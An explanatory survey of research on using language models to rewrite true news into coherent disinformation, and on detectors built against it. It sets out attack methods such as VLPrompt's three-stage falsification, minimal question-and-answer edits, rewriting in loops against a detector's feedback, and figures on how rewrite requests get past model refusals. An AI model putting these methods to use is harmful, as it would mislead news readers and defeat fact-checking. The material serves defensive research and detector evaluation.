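# Content-rewriting attacks that turn benign text into harmful text, and defences against them

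## What a content-rewriting attack is

A content-rewriting attack uses a large language model to turn a harmless text into a harmful one that still reads coherently. A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from a vast amount of text to write and edit on request. The original text may be a news report, a public notice or a harmless answer from a chatbot, and the rewritten version may be disinformation, propaganda, abuse or instructions for something dangerous. Most of the research concerns news.

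The document from which the attacker starts is the source text, *x*, and the attack produces a rewritten text, *x′*. The rewritten text must have some harmful property that the source lacks, and it must stay close to the source in topic, style or structure. In symbols:

*h*(*x*) = 0,  *h*(*x′*) = 1,  *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, *d* is the distance between the two texts, and *ε* is the largest distance the attacker will accept. Without the last condition, any harmful text would count as a rewrite of any harmless one.

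Studies differ considerably in what the rewrite must keep from the original text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), attackers insert false information into otherwise trustworthy articles, leaving most of the original wording unchanged. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the misleading version stay on topic and look plausible. A success rate measured under one condition is a poor guide to success under the other.

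### One notice, three rewrites

Suppose a town library puts up this notice:

> The town library will reopen on 3 May, after six weeks of repairs to the roof. Members may borrow books for three weeks.

An attacker can change a fact by replacing "3 May" with "3 June" in a library's reopening notice. Only one word changes, so *d* is tiny, but anyone who believes the notice stays away for an extra month. Both dates are equally plausible, so a reader can catch the error only by checking the original notice or asking the library.

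A rewrite can change a text's slant without changing its facts, as in "After shutting readers out for six weeks, the town library will finally reopen on 3 May. Members get a mere three weeks with a book." Every date and number is correct, but the wording invites readers to resent the library. Changing the tone or manner of a text while keeping its content is called style transfer. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) gives some evidence that tone can be changed without changing the facts. The researchers had news articles rewritten in positive, negative and neutral tones, and an expert who compared the rewrites with the originals found that they largely kept the central factual claims.

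A mere paraphrase might read: "Readers can return to the town library from 3 May, now that six weeks of work on the roof are over. Loans last three weeks." This changes far more words than the version with the false date, yet the notice is still harmless, so the amount of change is a bad guide to the harm. But paraphrasing can also introduce a slant that nobody asked for, and the usual similarity check may miss it. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found paraphrases whose sentiment had shifted even though they scored high on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning.

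### Kinds of harm

The notice illustrates falsehood and slant. Falsehood has the most evidence behind it, much of it about mixed-truth articles, which contain a few false claims among accurate ones. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) generated 6,798 fake articles, some from a bare instruction and some by distorting a fact. The distortions included altering a small detail, attaching a true claim to the wrong context and inventing a new context for it. The best model they tested as a fake-news detector caught 90 to 92% of the articles written from a bare instruction, but only 61 to 66% of those with small alterations. The collection contains no genuine news, so these results don't show how often the model would mislabel genuine articles as fake.

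Rewriting neutral text as abuse is a different sort of rewriting, because the result isn't meant to pass for the original. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen models to produce toxic counterparts of neutral texts, as training data for programs that clean up toxic language. The models used a small, repetitive set of insults, and programs trained on their output did up to 30% worse than programs trained on human examples. "Abuse" is also a loose term. In *Guardians and Offenders*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 372 studies of harmful content and sorted it into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, with considerable overlap. Harassment had been studied less than its prevalence warrants.

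When the attacker wants dangerous instructions, the starting text is usually a chatbot's own harmless answer. The main method is decomposition, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

### Why start from a real document

Early attempts to have a model invent fake news stories failed to fool automated checks because the stories lacked detail or consistency, according to *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024). A real article already has names, figures, quotations, a sensible order and a professional voice. The attacker Sun and colleagues imagine wants to make the facts false while keeping a single theme and the original's style, without doing extra research. Their method, VLPrompt, does this in stages.

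Schuster and colleagues give an older reason as well, citing psychological studies in which liars stray as little as possible from the truth, partly to keep thinking well of themselves and partly to avoid being caught. They also mention a long-lived Wikipedia hoax in which many of the "facts" were slightly altered true ones.

Huang and colleagues tested whether starting from a real source helps models write misleading articles. They had seven recent models produce such articles on 60 topics by seven methods, once from scratch and once by rewriting a factual article, for 5,880 attempts in all. A language model calibrated against two human annotators scored the results. The rewrites carried stronger signals of a credible source, such as references to real institutions, under six of the seven methods, but they resembled proper journalism more closely under only four.

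Working from a source may also make the attacker's text easier to check. Under six of the seven methods, the judge expected the rewrites to take less effort to check than the inventions. This is plausible because a fact-checker can compare a rewritten article with the true original, if they can find it, but has little to look up when both the expert and the finding are invented.

### What stands in the way

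A detector is a program that classifies a text, for example as real or fake news. It usually gives each text a suspicion score, and researchers often sum up its quality as ROC-AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine text:

ROC-AUC = P(score of a fake > score of a genuine text)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. F1, another common measure, combines the share of flagged texts that are fake with the share of fakes that the detector flags.

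A detector given only the altered library notice has very little evidence. With retrieval, the system also looks up related documents, such as the library's own web page, for a model to use as evidence.

Other defences act before the harmful text is released. Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. A guard model is a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. Neither constrains an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) on a private machine without a guard model.

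### Laundering

If a model paraphrases the notice with the false date, 3 June, it changes only the wording of a text that was already false. Paraphrasing text that is already harmful so that it is harder to recognise is called laundering. In the notation above, *h*(*x*) was already 1 before the paraphrase.

Chen and Shu (2023) made this distinction early, in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* Some of their methods rewrite a misleading passage while preserving its meaning. Another, which they call information manipulation, falsifies a factual passage. The same ten readers judged both kinds and spotted 34% of the manipulated articles and 38% of the paraphrased ones, compared with 41% of misinformation written by people. They spotted 24% when the model had also made a misleading passage more convincing in style. The exact figures matter little now because the panel was small and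 the generator was the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

The study does show why researchers so often treat the two together. A reader or a detector sees only the finished article, with no sign of how it was produced. The same model can do either job, and an attacker can do one after the other. Wang and colleagues, for example, have a model write a false article and then have a model polish it.

Results on laundering are therefore relevant to rewriting attacks, at least where a detector relies on wording, but they are mixed. Das and Dodge found that all 17 detectors they tested on COVID-19 news did worse after paraphrasing, but a second collection, of politicians' statements, showed no consistent pattern. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) reports that rephrasing by two commercial models cut detectors' F1 by 40% on average for "pink slime", low-quality content disguised as local news.

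A defender who traces a rewritten notice to its source finds the truth, while the source of a laundered notice contains the same lie in other words. A filter on the model's input, however, has harmful text to detect only in the laundering case, because a rewriting attack starts from a clean source.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these attacks. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, classify the rewording of deceptive claims as "content camouflage". *PADBen* (2025) uses "laundering" for paraphrasing machine-written text to disguise its origin. That is a separate matter, since the text may be true.

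### From word swaps to instructions

People tried to corrupt real news by machine well before language models could do it well. Early methods shuffled words or substituted them at random, and human readers could easily see that something was wrong. *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?* (Bhat and Parthasarathy, 2020) is a late example of this approach. Its rules replaced words with antonyms, swapped the people or organisations in a sentence, and scaled numbers up or down at random. One rule turned "last year" into "first year" in a sentence about Google's spending, and another changed the Mueller report's ten instances of possible obstruction of justice to 67,497. Detectors at the time missed nearly all the articles with altered numbers, because they looked for signs of machine authorship and most of each article was still human prose.

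Machine-written text became fluent in about 2019. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model that could write a whole news article to fit a given headline, date, author and website. Readers rated Grover's versions of articles from propaganda sites as more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19. By the definitions above, this is closer to laundering than to a rewriting attack, because the originals were already propaganda. It is also only loosely rewriting, because Grover was given the headline and other details but not the body of the article.

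Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could rewrite existing news articles to shift their tone, worldview and conclusion towards a chosen theme. They called this "narrative manipulation" in their 2021 report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. GPT-3 did it reasonably well with little human help, though the test was small.

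After that, the argument was largely about money. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) gives an example in which more than one in five machine-written posts are usable, and a person can read at least five posts in the time it takes to write one. If running the model costs almost nothing, a propagandist can save money by picking from its output instead of writing posts. Models that follow plain instructions lowered the cost further because they needed no special training for the job.

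For a while, supplying a source document also seemed to help attackers avoid refusals. When Chen and Shu tested ChatGPT in 2023, it complied with 87 of 100 requests to falsify a factual passage, but only 5 of 100 requests to write misinformation from nothing. By 2026, this advantage had disappeared for direct requests. The models that Huang and colleagues tested complied with 15% of direct requests for a misleading rewrite and 32% of direct requests for a fabrication. The wording of the requests differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough. Less direct methods got far higher compliance in 2026, and with most of them it was again easier to get a rewrite than a fabrication.

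In the 2026 study, an article cost about 1.5 US cents to generate and 18 cents to check, averaged over rewrites and fabrications. The checker was an AI agent with web search, and a human fact-checker would cost much more. Influence operations exploit this low cost of generation. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of websites, fills its pages with rewritten news.

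## Turning a true article into a false one in stages

A rewritten article that contradicts itself is of little use to a propagandist, however easy it is to produce. Suppose a local paper expands the library notice into a story in which the library closed on 22 March for six weeks of roof repairs and will reopen on 3 May. If an attacker changes only the reopening date, to 3 June, the story contradicts itself, because 22 March to 3 June is more than ten weeks. The attacker also has to change the closing date or the length of the repairs, and perhaps a quotation from the librarian about opening in time for the May exams.

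### Why one change forces others

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define this kind of contradiction, which they call a continuity error. Let *F* be the set of all the statements that a story presents as true. A statement *φ* in the story is a continuity error if the other statements imply that it is false:

*F* ∖ {*φ*} ⟹ ¬*φ*

In the library story, the closing date and the six weeks together imply that the library doesn't reopen on 3 June. Ahuja and colleagues extend the definition to include the knowledge readers bring to a text. For example, a reopening on 25 December would seem odd even if no other sentence ruled it out.

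The closing date, the six weeks and the false reopening date can't all be true, but neither the definition nor logic alone determines which one to give up. A model can therefore make the story consistent by restoring 3 May as the reopening date.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that when they had a model alter a single detail and rewrite the article to fit, it tended to restore the true detail while smoothing out the inconsistency. Newer models still sometimes do something similar. In 17 of the 480 articles that Wang and colleagues checked by hand for their 2026 collection, the generator had corrected the intended falsehood, though perhaps only because it had learned the true fact. Models have related trouble with honest editing. *DocMEdit* (2025) analyses the errors models make when they update a document to reflect new facts. In 8.6% of those errors, the model ignored the new fact, and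 in 78.4% it added unsupported material.

This difficulty predates chatbots. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) took five-sentence stories, replaced the second sentence with one that contradicted it, and had models revise the last three to fit, changing as little as possible. For example, if a boy dresses up as a werewolf instead of a vampire, he no longer needs a black cape. The models, GPT and GPT-2, generally struggled. In the published examples, models that hadn't been trained on human rewrites abandoned the original plot, while models that had been trained on them copied the plot and changed only a word or two. A story about a footballer who trips over another player became one about a guitarist who trips over his guitar during a song.

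Contradictions help a defender only if somebody notices them, and people often don't. Ahuja and colleagues asked nine undergraduates studying English whether short stories contained a continuity error. The stories averaged 731 words, about the length of a news article. The students were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did equally well. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time.

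Models have become much better at avoiding contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for long stories and had another model count the contradictions. GPT-4o, from 2024, made 0.711 per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.305 and GPT-5 made 0.113. Errors grew roughly in proportion to length, so at these rates GPT-4o would make about one contradiction in every 28 articles of 500 words, and GPT-5 about one in every 177.

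That extrapolation favours the models. They wrote fiction, so they didn't have to reconcile new falsehoods with old facts, and the model that counted their errors probably missed some. The most common errors were in factual details and the order of events, both of which a false date disturbs. Even so, coherence is clearly less of an obstacle than it was when Sun and colleagues designed their attack, and stronger models than any of these now exist.

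### How VLPrompt works

VLPrompt, a method Sun and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the conflict by changing an article's conclusion and its evidence together. It dates from the GPT-4 period, so it no longer indicates what current models can do, but it is a clear example of the design.

The model first lists the key elements of a true article, such as its events, the relations between them and the opinions it reports. It then changes some of these elements so that they all support a different conclusion. Finally, it writes a new article from the altered list, matching the style and length of the original.

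For the library story, the first stage's list would include the closing date, the roof repairs, the six-week closure and the reopening date. The second stage might turn the successful repair into a failed one, and would then also have to delay the reopening, lengthen the closure and change the librarian's quotation to match. The third stage would write up the altered facts as a local news story.

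All three stages happen in one request to the model, and the attacker supplies only the true article. Unlike the RADAR system, VLPrompt works without feedback from a detector.

The "VL" stands for "variational-autoencoder-like". An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses an input into a short code while the other rebuilds the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the first network produces a probability distribution over codes, so that sampling from it yields new outputs that resemble the old ones. A conditional variational autoencoder takes an extra input, such as a label, that steers the result. In the analogy, the list of key elements is the code, and the malicious theme and the writing style are the conditions. Sun and colleagues write the distribution of false articles as:

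P(*X′*) = Σ P(*X′* | *Z*, *C*ₜ, *C*ₛ) P(*Z*, *C*ₜ, *C*ₛ)

Here *X′* is the false article, *Z* the list of elements, *C*ₜ the theme and *C*ₛ the style. The formula multiplies the probability of each combination of elements, theme and style by the probability that the model writes *X′* from it, then adds up the results.

The true article doesn't appear in this formula, although the list obviously depends on it. With the true article *x* put back in, and the theme and style fixed, each stage gets a factor of its own:

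P(*x′* | *x*, *c*ₜ, *c*ₛ) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*z′* | *z*, *c*ₜ) · P(*x′* | *z′*, *c*ₛ)

The sum runs over the possible true lists *z* and altered lists *z′*. The method should help with coherence because the last factor in this version depends on the altered list and not on the original article, so if the list is consistent, no leftover true detail can contradict it. In practice the separation is imperfect, because the original is still part of the model's input while it writes.

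The analogy is also loose because a real conditional variational autoencoder learns its codes and probabilities through training. VLPrompt is a set of written instructions to an existing model, and using it doesn't involve training or calculating any of these probabilities.

### The summary and question-and-answer methods

Sun and colleagues compared VLPrompt with two simpler methods, both adapted from earlier work. In one, the summary method, the model rewrites a true article so that it takes a different overall view. They trace this method to *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), in which Su, Cardie and Nakov made their fake articles with a technique from *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023). In that technique, ChatGPT wrote an article to match the headline and description of an existing fake story.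 The original technique wasn't a content-rewriting attack, because it started from a false story.

The weakness of the summary method, according to Sun and colleagues, is that a model thinking about the article as a whole can't match each example in the original with a false counterpart, so it drops details. Ahuja and colleagues found that condensing a story can also damage its logic. Their detector flagged continuity errors in 31% of a set of fairy tales, but in at least 45% of the summaries that models wrote of them. One summary left out the moment when a dragon's brothers wake him, so he chases a prince in the middle of a year-long sleep. (Some of the 31% were presumably false alarms, so the increase matters more than the level.)

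The question-and-answer method changes less of the article. The model generates a question about the article, answers it, changes the answer, and edits the article as little as possible to support the new answer. It then answers the question again from the edited article, and the attacker keeps the article only if the answer has changed.

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) tested the effect of planting false passages in the text collections that question-answering systems search. On questions about COVID-19 news, true passages lightly edited to make them false cut one system's rate of exactly correct answers from 23.6% to 19.3%, though they made up only about 0.1% of the collection. Restating the false answer in ten different ways cut the rate to 11.7%, so misleading such a system, at least in 2023, didn't require a coherent article.

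In both original methods, the researchers supplied the false headline or false answer. Sun and colleagues left this out so that all the methods would start from the true article alone. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply to the adapted versions and are little evidence of how well the originals would have done.

### The cost of a usable article

Each attempt took two requests, one to write the article and one to have a model check that it differed from the original in more than wording. If a share *p* of attempts passes the check, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each usable article, so:

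requests per usable article = 2 / *p*

VLPrompt passed 64.7% of the time, which gives 2 / 0.647 = 3.09 requests. Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, produced 160 usable articles from 1,360 originals, or 11.8%, which gives 2 / 0.118 = 16.95 requests.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Vicuna's comes from a variant in which the model first adopts a persona with a motive for distorting the story. The main model needed 4.24 requests with that variant, so Vicuna needed four times as many, not five and a half times. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to a small model struggling with long, complicated instructions.

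| Method | Share of attempts that passed | Requests per usable article | Readers' "fake" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLPrompt | 0.647 | 3.09 | 0.125 |
| VLPrompt with persona | 0.472 | 4.24 | 0.250 |
| Persona, no style matching | 0.478 | 4.18 | 0.563 |
| Persona, run on GPT-4 | 0.527 | 3.80 | 0.436 |
| Persona, run on Vicuna | 0.118 | 16.95 | 0.344 |
| Summary | 0.580 | 3.45 | 0.281 |
| Question and answer, broad question | 0.126 | 15.87 | 0.383 |
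| Question and answer, question on a detail | 0.084 | 23.81 | 0.313 |

(The last column comes from the human study described below. A score of 0 means that the article looked real and 1 that it looked fake.)

The question-and-answer method looks very inefficient here partly because the check favours methods that change an article's theme, while this method deliberately changes as little as it can. Two people reviewed 80 articles that had passed the check and 80 that had failed. They agreed with every pass, but 23 of the failures puzzled them because those articles did differ from the originals, though only in minor ways. A library story with one false date might well fail the check, even though it could mislead people.

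If 23 in 80 of every method's failures were usable after all, the success rate of the broad question-and-answer method would rise from 0.126 to about 0.38, and the requests it needs per success would fall from 15.87 to 5.3. VLPrompt would need 2.7, so its advantage would shrink from a factor of five to a factor of two. The puzzling cases were probably not spread so evenly, and if more of them came from the question-and-answer method, the gap would shrink further.

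### VLPFN and the detectors

The articles went into VLPFN, a dataset of medical news. It has 1,360 genuine articles from the US National Institutes of Health and the health website WebMD, 469 human-written fakes from the archives of fact-checking sites, and 1,345 fakes written by models. Sun and colleagues trained seven detectors on it and tested ChatGPT-3.5 as a detector.

DualEmo, which looks for emotional signals in the text, was the most accurate detector and classified 84.2% of articles correctly. A version of Llama 2 with extra training had the best F1, 0.859. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 59.2% of the time and caught only 41% of the fakes. FN-BERT caught 99% of them, but it did so by flagging nearly every article as fake. Its F1 was 0.729, about the same as a program would score by flagging every article, since about 57% of VLPFN is fake.

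All of these results pool the human-written fakes with eight kinds of machine-written ones. They show that VLPFN was fairly hard for detectors of the time, but not that VLPrompt's articles were harder to catch than the others.

Detectors were much more accurate without the human-written fakes. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 97.1%, and DualEmo's from 84.2% to 92.8%. Sun and colleagues infer that machine-written fakes resemble genuine news more closely than human-written fakes do, and that a detector trained on all three therefore confuses machine-written fakes with genuine articles.

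A simpler explanation is that a detector can do well just by recognising machine prose, because without the human-written fakes, every fake in the dataset is machine-written and every genuine article is human-written. Su and colleagues showed how strong this shortcut can be by training a detector on genuine articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased and fakes that people had written, so that machine prose always meant genuine news. The detector caught only 4% of machine-written fakes. When a third of the fakes in training were machine-written, it caught 98%. VLPFN has no machine-written genuine articles that would expose the shortcut, so the 97.1% figure may be a poor measure of how well a detector recognises falsehood.

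### What the human study can support

Sun and colleagues had two readers judge 80 fake articles (ten from each method) and ten genuine ones, using six measures that each ran from 0 to 1. The readers scored whether an article looked fake, had a neutral tone, gave concrete details and kept to one main idea. They then compared each fake with its original and scored how clearly it showed a malicious intention and how much of the theme had changed.

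VLPrompt's articles got the lowest score for looking fake, 0.125, compared with 0.281 for the summary method and 0.383 for the broad question-and-answer method. But each score rests on ten articles and two readers, which makes twenty judgements. If those judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ would be at most about:

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/20 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/20 )

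The gap between VLPrompt and the summary method is 0.156, with a standard error of 0.12. That is about 1.25 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gap between VLPrompt and the broad question-and-answer method is just under two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since both readers scored the same articles and there were many methods to compare.

The appendix supports this. Sun and colleagues ran a significance test on the combined results from readers and detectors and found no significant difference between VLPrompt and either the summary method or the broad question-and-answer method. VLPrompt did differ significantly from its own persona variants. The paper's claim that VLPrompt is significantly more deceptive than other methods therefore doesn't hold for the two baselines that matter most.

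The measure closest to VLPrompt's purpose is whether an article keeps to one main idea. VLPrompt and the summary method both scored 0.938 on it, while the broad question-and-answer method scored 0.844, a difference of about one judgement in ten. The question-and-answer method scored higher than VLPrompt on concrete details (0.931 to 0.813), as expected, because it leaves most of the article unchanged. So the study offers little evidence that changing theme and evidence together makes an article more coherent than the simpler methods do.

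The evidence for the third stage is somewhat better. With the persona variant, dropping the instruction to match the original's style raised the score for looking fake from 0.250 to 0.563, at almost the same cost. That difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

Larger studies have found readers harder to fool. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a university competition in which 110 participants used language models to create 252 fake stories and 84 people tried to detect them. The detectors were right about the fakes roughly 60% of the time, as were language models. Chen and Shu's readers did worse, but still better than VLPrompt's figure of 0.125. The tasks differed, but it would be unwise to assume that readers in general miss seven out of eight fakes.

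### How much to change

The more a rewrite changes a true article, the more it misleads, but the less of the original's credibility it keeps. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023), known as F3, had GPT-3.5 falsify true articles and social media posts to three degrees, called minor, major and critical. The model also paraphrased true texts, so the dataset, unlike VLPFN, included both true and false machine-written texts.

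Of 43,272 generated texts, 27,667 survived the quality checks. The first check removed 3,617 texts whose logical relation to the original was wrong, such as supposed paraphrases that contradicted it. The second used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well two texts agree on facts, to remove 3,281 fakes that agreed too closely with their originals and 8,707 paraphrases that didn't agree closely enough. Judging by the dataset's final make-up, the second check removed about 16% of the fakes and 45% of the paraphrases that had passed the first. GPT-3.5 apparently had more trouble keeping facts than changing them, although the comparison depends on where the researchers set the two thresholds.

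The second check causes the same problem as the one in VLPrompt. It kept only fakes that scored 0.36 or less out of 1 for agreement with their originals. An article with one false date agrees with its original almost everywhere, so the check probably removed many of the subtlest fakes. The changes that F3 calls "minor" are therefore larger than the word suggests.

Lucas and colleagues expected minor changes to be the hardest to detect and concluded that all models did worse on them. Their scores only partly support this. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for fakes and the F1 for genuine texts. With GPT-3.5 as the detector, the scores for articles based on news from before September 2021 were 0.819, 0.836 and 0.848 for minor, major and critical changes. For articles based on later news they were 0.709, 0.714 and 0.679, which makes critical changes the hardest to detect, but that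 set had only 163 fake articles and 23 genuine ones, too few to be conclusive. For social media posts, the scores rose in the expected order in both periods, from 0.600 to 0.764 on the older posts and from 0.607 to 0.683 on the newer ones. Detectors with special training on the older articles scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every degree of change.

More recent work, including Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as detectors, supports the idea that small distortions are harder to catch. Huang and colleagues came closest to repeating Sun and colleagues' comparison of methods in 2026. They tested seven methods, which didn't include VLPrompt, but one descends from the same work as the question-and-answer baseline. Averaged over seven recent models, that method avoided a refusal in 74% of rewriting attempts. This is about six times the baseline's 2024 figure, but the two aren't directly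 comparable because Huang and colleagues didn't require the article's theme to change.

A fact-checking agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the original articles, 76% after the question-and-answer rewrites, and 25% after rewrites by a method that relies on persuasive evidence. The question-and-answer rewrites looked more like legitimate journalism than the persuasive-evidence rewrites, scoring 80 out of 100 compared with 66. They also seemed easier to check, with an expected effort of 40 out of 100 compared with 68.

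The pattern is weaker across all seven methods than these two suggest. One method left 79% of claims supported but scored only 63 for resemblance to journalism. The methods also differ in much more than the amount they change, so comparing them isn't a controlled test like the one F3 attempted.

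## Rewriting with feedback from a detector, and training detectors on the result

VLPrompt works without a detector, but an attacker who has one to practise on can write a version, read the verdict and revise. Suppose a detector with retrieval checks the library notice with the false date of 3 June and reports that the library's web page gives the date as 3 May. The attacker now knows which falsehood was caught, and can restore the true date and falsify a different detail.

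Defenders can run the same loop. Adversarial training means training a detector on attacks made to defeat it, and the loop supplies the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowdworkers tried to write messages that they found offensive but that a classifier marked as safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on those messages and the workers tried again, for three rounds. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Language models can now write these messages in place of crowdworkers.

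### Why test sets go stale

A detector's score on an old test set may partly reflect what it memorized in training. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, collected 3,212 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and 9,244 from PolitiFact, which covers mostly political claims. On Snopes, GPT-4o without retrieval was almost perfect on older claims, which it had probably seen in training, and clearly worse on claims from after its training data ended. Google search results made it nearly perfect again, but a search for a claim that fact-checkers have already judged can return their verdict, which the model only has to copy.

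The trend reversed on PolitiFact, where detectors without retrieval did better on recent claims than on old ones, even on claims made after the models' release. RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less knowledge of the world, showed the same trend after training on the task. The trend persisted when Chen and colleagues removed the speaker and date, and when they paraphrased the claims. From reading examples, they concluded that recent false claims on the site are more sensational, so a detector can pick them out without checking facts.

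Rewriting today's news avoids most of these problems. The models can't have memorised the events, and no fact-checker has yet published a verdict on the false version. The false version also takes its tone from a genuine report, so sensational wording is less likely to give it away.

### Six rounds against a detector that searches

Chen and colleagues took 431 stories that NBC News published between 1 and 13 March 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they used. The stories averaged about 41 words, closer to news briefs than to articles. GPT-4o did the rewriting, checking and detecting.

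In each round, the model wrote eight candidate rewrites of a story. It then judged ten times whether each candidate contradicted the true original, and a candidate survived only if more than eight of the ten judgements said that it did. More than 60% of the wording also had to overlap with the original. The detector scored the surviving candidates for plausibility, and the highest scorer went through to the next round together with the detector's written reasons for doubting it. In the notation used earlier, each round chose:

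*x′* = arg max *g*(*u* | *c*),  over candidates *u* with *h*(*u*) = 1 and *d*(*x*, *u*) ≤ *ε*

Here *g* is the detector's plausibility score and *c* is the evidence it retrieved. The contradiction check stands in for *h*, and the limit on edits stands in for *ε*.

The evidence came from a collection of 811,000 news articles published in the same month. Chen and colleagues removed all NBC News articles and all exact copies of the stories, so the detector had to compare each story with other outlets' reporting. They also reviewed the final fakes by hand and threw out 29 that weren't false, which left 402 pairs of true and false stories. About 7% of rewrites failed in this way in both the first round and the last, so a rise in accurate rewrites doesn't explain why the later fakes were harder to detect. People who could use Google classified 99% of a sample of 100 correctly.

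The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC on the fakes from the first and last rounds.

| Detector | No retrieval | News collection | Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.585 → 0.488 | 0.824 → 0.649 | 0.931 → 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.605 → 0.540 | 0.813 → 0.674 | 0.933 → 0.866 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.586 → 0.516 | 0.749 → 0.628 | 0.826 → 0.737 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.570 → 0.507 | 0.761 → 0.624 | 0.841 → 0.766 |
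| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 → 0.503 | 0.693 → 0.576 | 0.782 → 0.693 |

The attack used feedback from GPT-4o with the news collection, and that detector lost the most, 0.175. The other four had no part in producing the fakes but still lost between 0.117 and 0.139 with the same collection, about two thirds to four fifths as much. With Google, GPT-4o lost only 0.070, about the same as the others. The attack had apparently adapted partly to GPT-4o and partly to the contents of the news collection.

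Without retrieval, every detector performed close to chance from the first round. GPT-4o scored 0.585 on the first-round fakes, compared with 0.818 to 0.888 without retrieval on earlier sets of machine-written fakes by Su and colleagues and by Chen and Shu. Most of the extra difficulty was therefore present before the loop had changed the fakes much. The most likely reason is that the news was more recent, although the sets also differ in other ways.

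None of these models is newer than 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the comparison between kinds of feedback is probably more durable. When the attacker got reasons from a detector without retrieval, the ROC-AUC of GPT-4o with the news collection fell from 0.851 in the first round to 0.714 in the sixth. With reasons based on retrieved evidence, it fell from 0.824 to 0.649. Chen and colleagues sum this up as "stronger defenders enable stronger attackers", although the fall without retrieval was already about four-fifths as large as the fall with it.

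One of their examples shows how a fake can get through even when the detector identifies an error. An early rewrite moved an Iranian parliamentary election to Saudi Arabia. The detector noted that Saudi Arabia doesn't elect a parliament and scored the rewrite 2.06 out of 10. Two rounds later, the election was back in Iran with a different detail falsified, and the score was 3.52. By the fifth round it was 9.17, although the detector's written reasons mentioned that other sources gave a different date for the election. The score and the reasons came from separate requests to the model, so they could be inconsistent. When GPT-4o had Google results, having it reason before scoring raised its ROC-AUC only slightly, from 0.847 to 0.862.

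### RADAR

*RADAR* ("Retrieval-Augmented Detector with Adversarial Refinement"; Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop to train a detector. A generator model alters facts in real articles while the detector learns to catch the altered versions, and both models change from round to round.

The design derives from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. These work well for images because a small change in a pixel produces a small change in the detector's output, which shows how to adjust the generator. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so earlier systems for text used the detector's score as a reward. But training was often unstable, and a score doesn't show what was wrong with a fake. Ma and colleagues give the generator a written critique instead.

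The generator is a small open-weight model of about four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3-4B or Phi-3.5-mini, in separate experiments. For each rewrite, the program picks one of five kinds of factual change at random. Applied to the library notice, they would be:

- replacing a person, organisation or place, so that a different library reopens;
- changing a number or date, such as 3 May to 3 June;
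- reversing an outcome, so that the library stays closed;
- giving a false cause, such as a flood in place of the roof repairs;
- adding an invented supporting detail, such as a quotation from a builder.

The generator also sees related genuine articles, which it uses as models of style and not as facts to preserve.

The detector is DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder model, which classifies text instead of generating it. Retraining it takes little compute, and most of its original training data ended in early 2021, so it is unlikely to have memorised the 2024 news in the test. For each article, the detector retrieves the three most similar passages from the collection of about 811,000 articles built for Chen and colleagues' study. It takes the article and these passages as input and outputs a probability *p* that the article is real.

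Training adjusts the detector to reduce its cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

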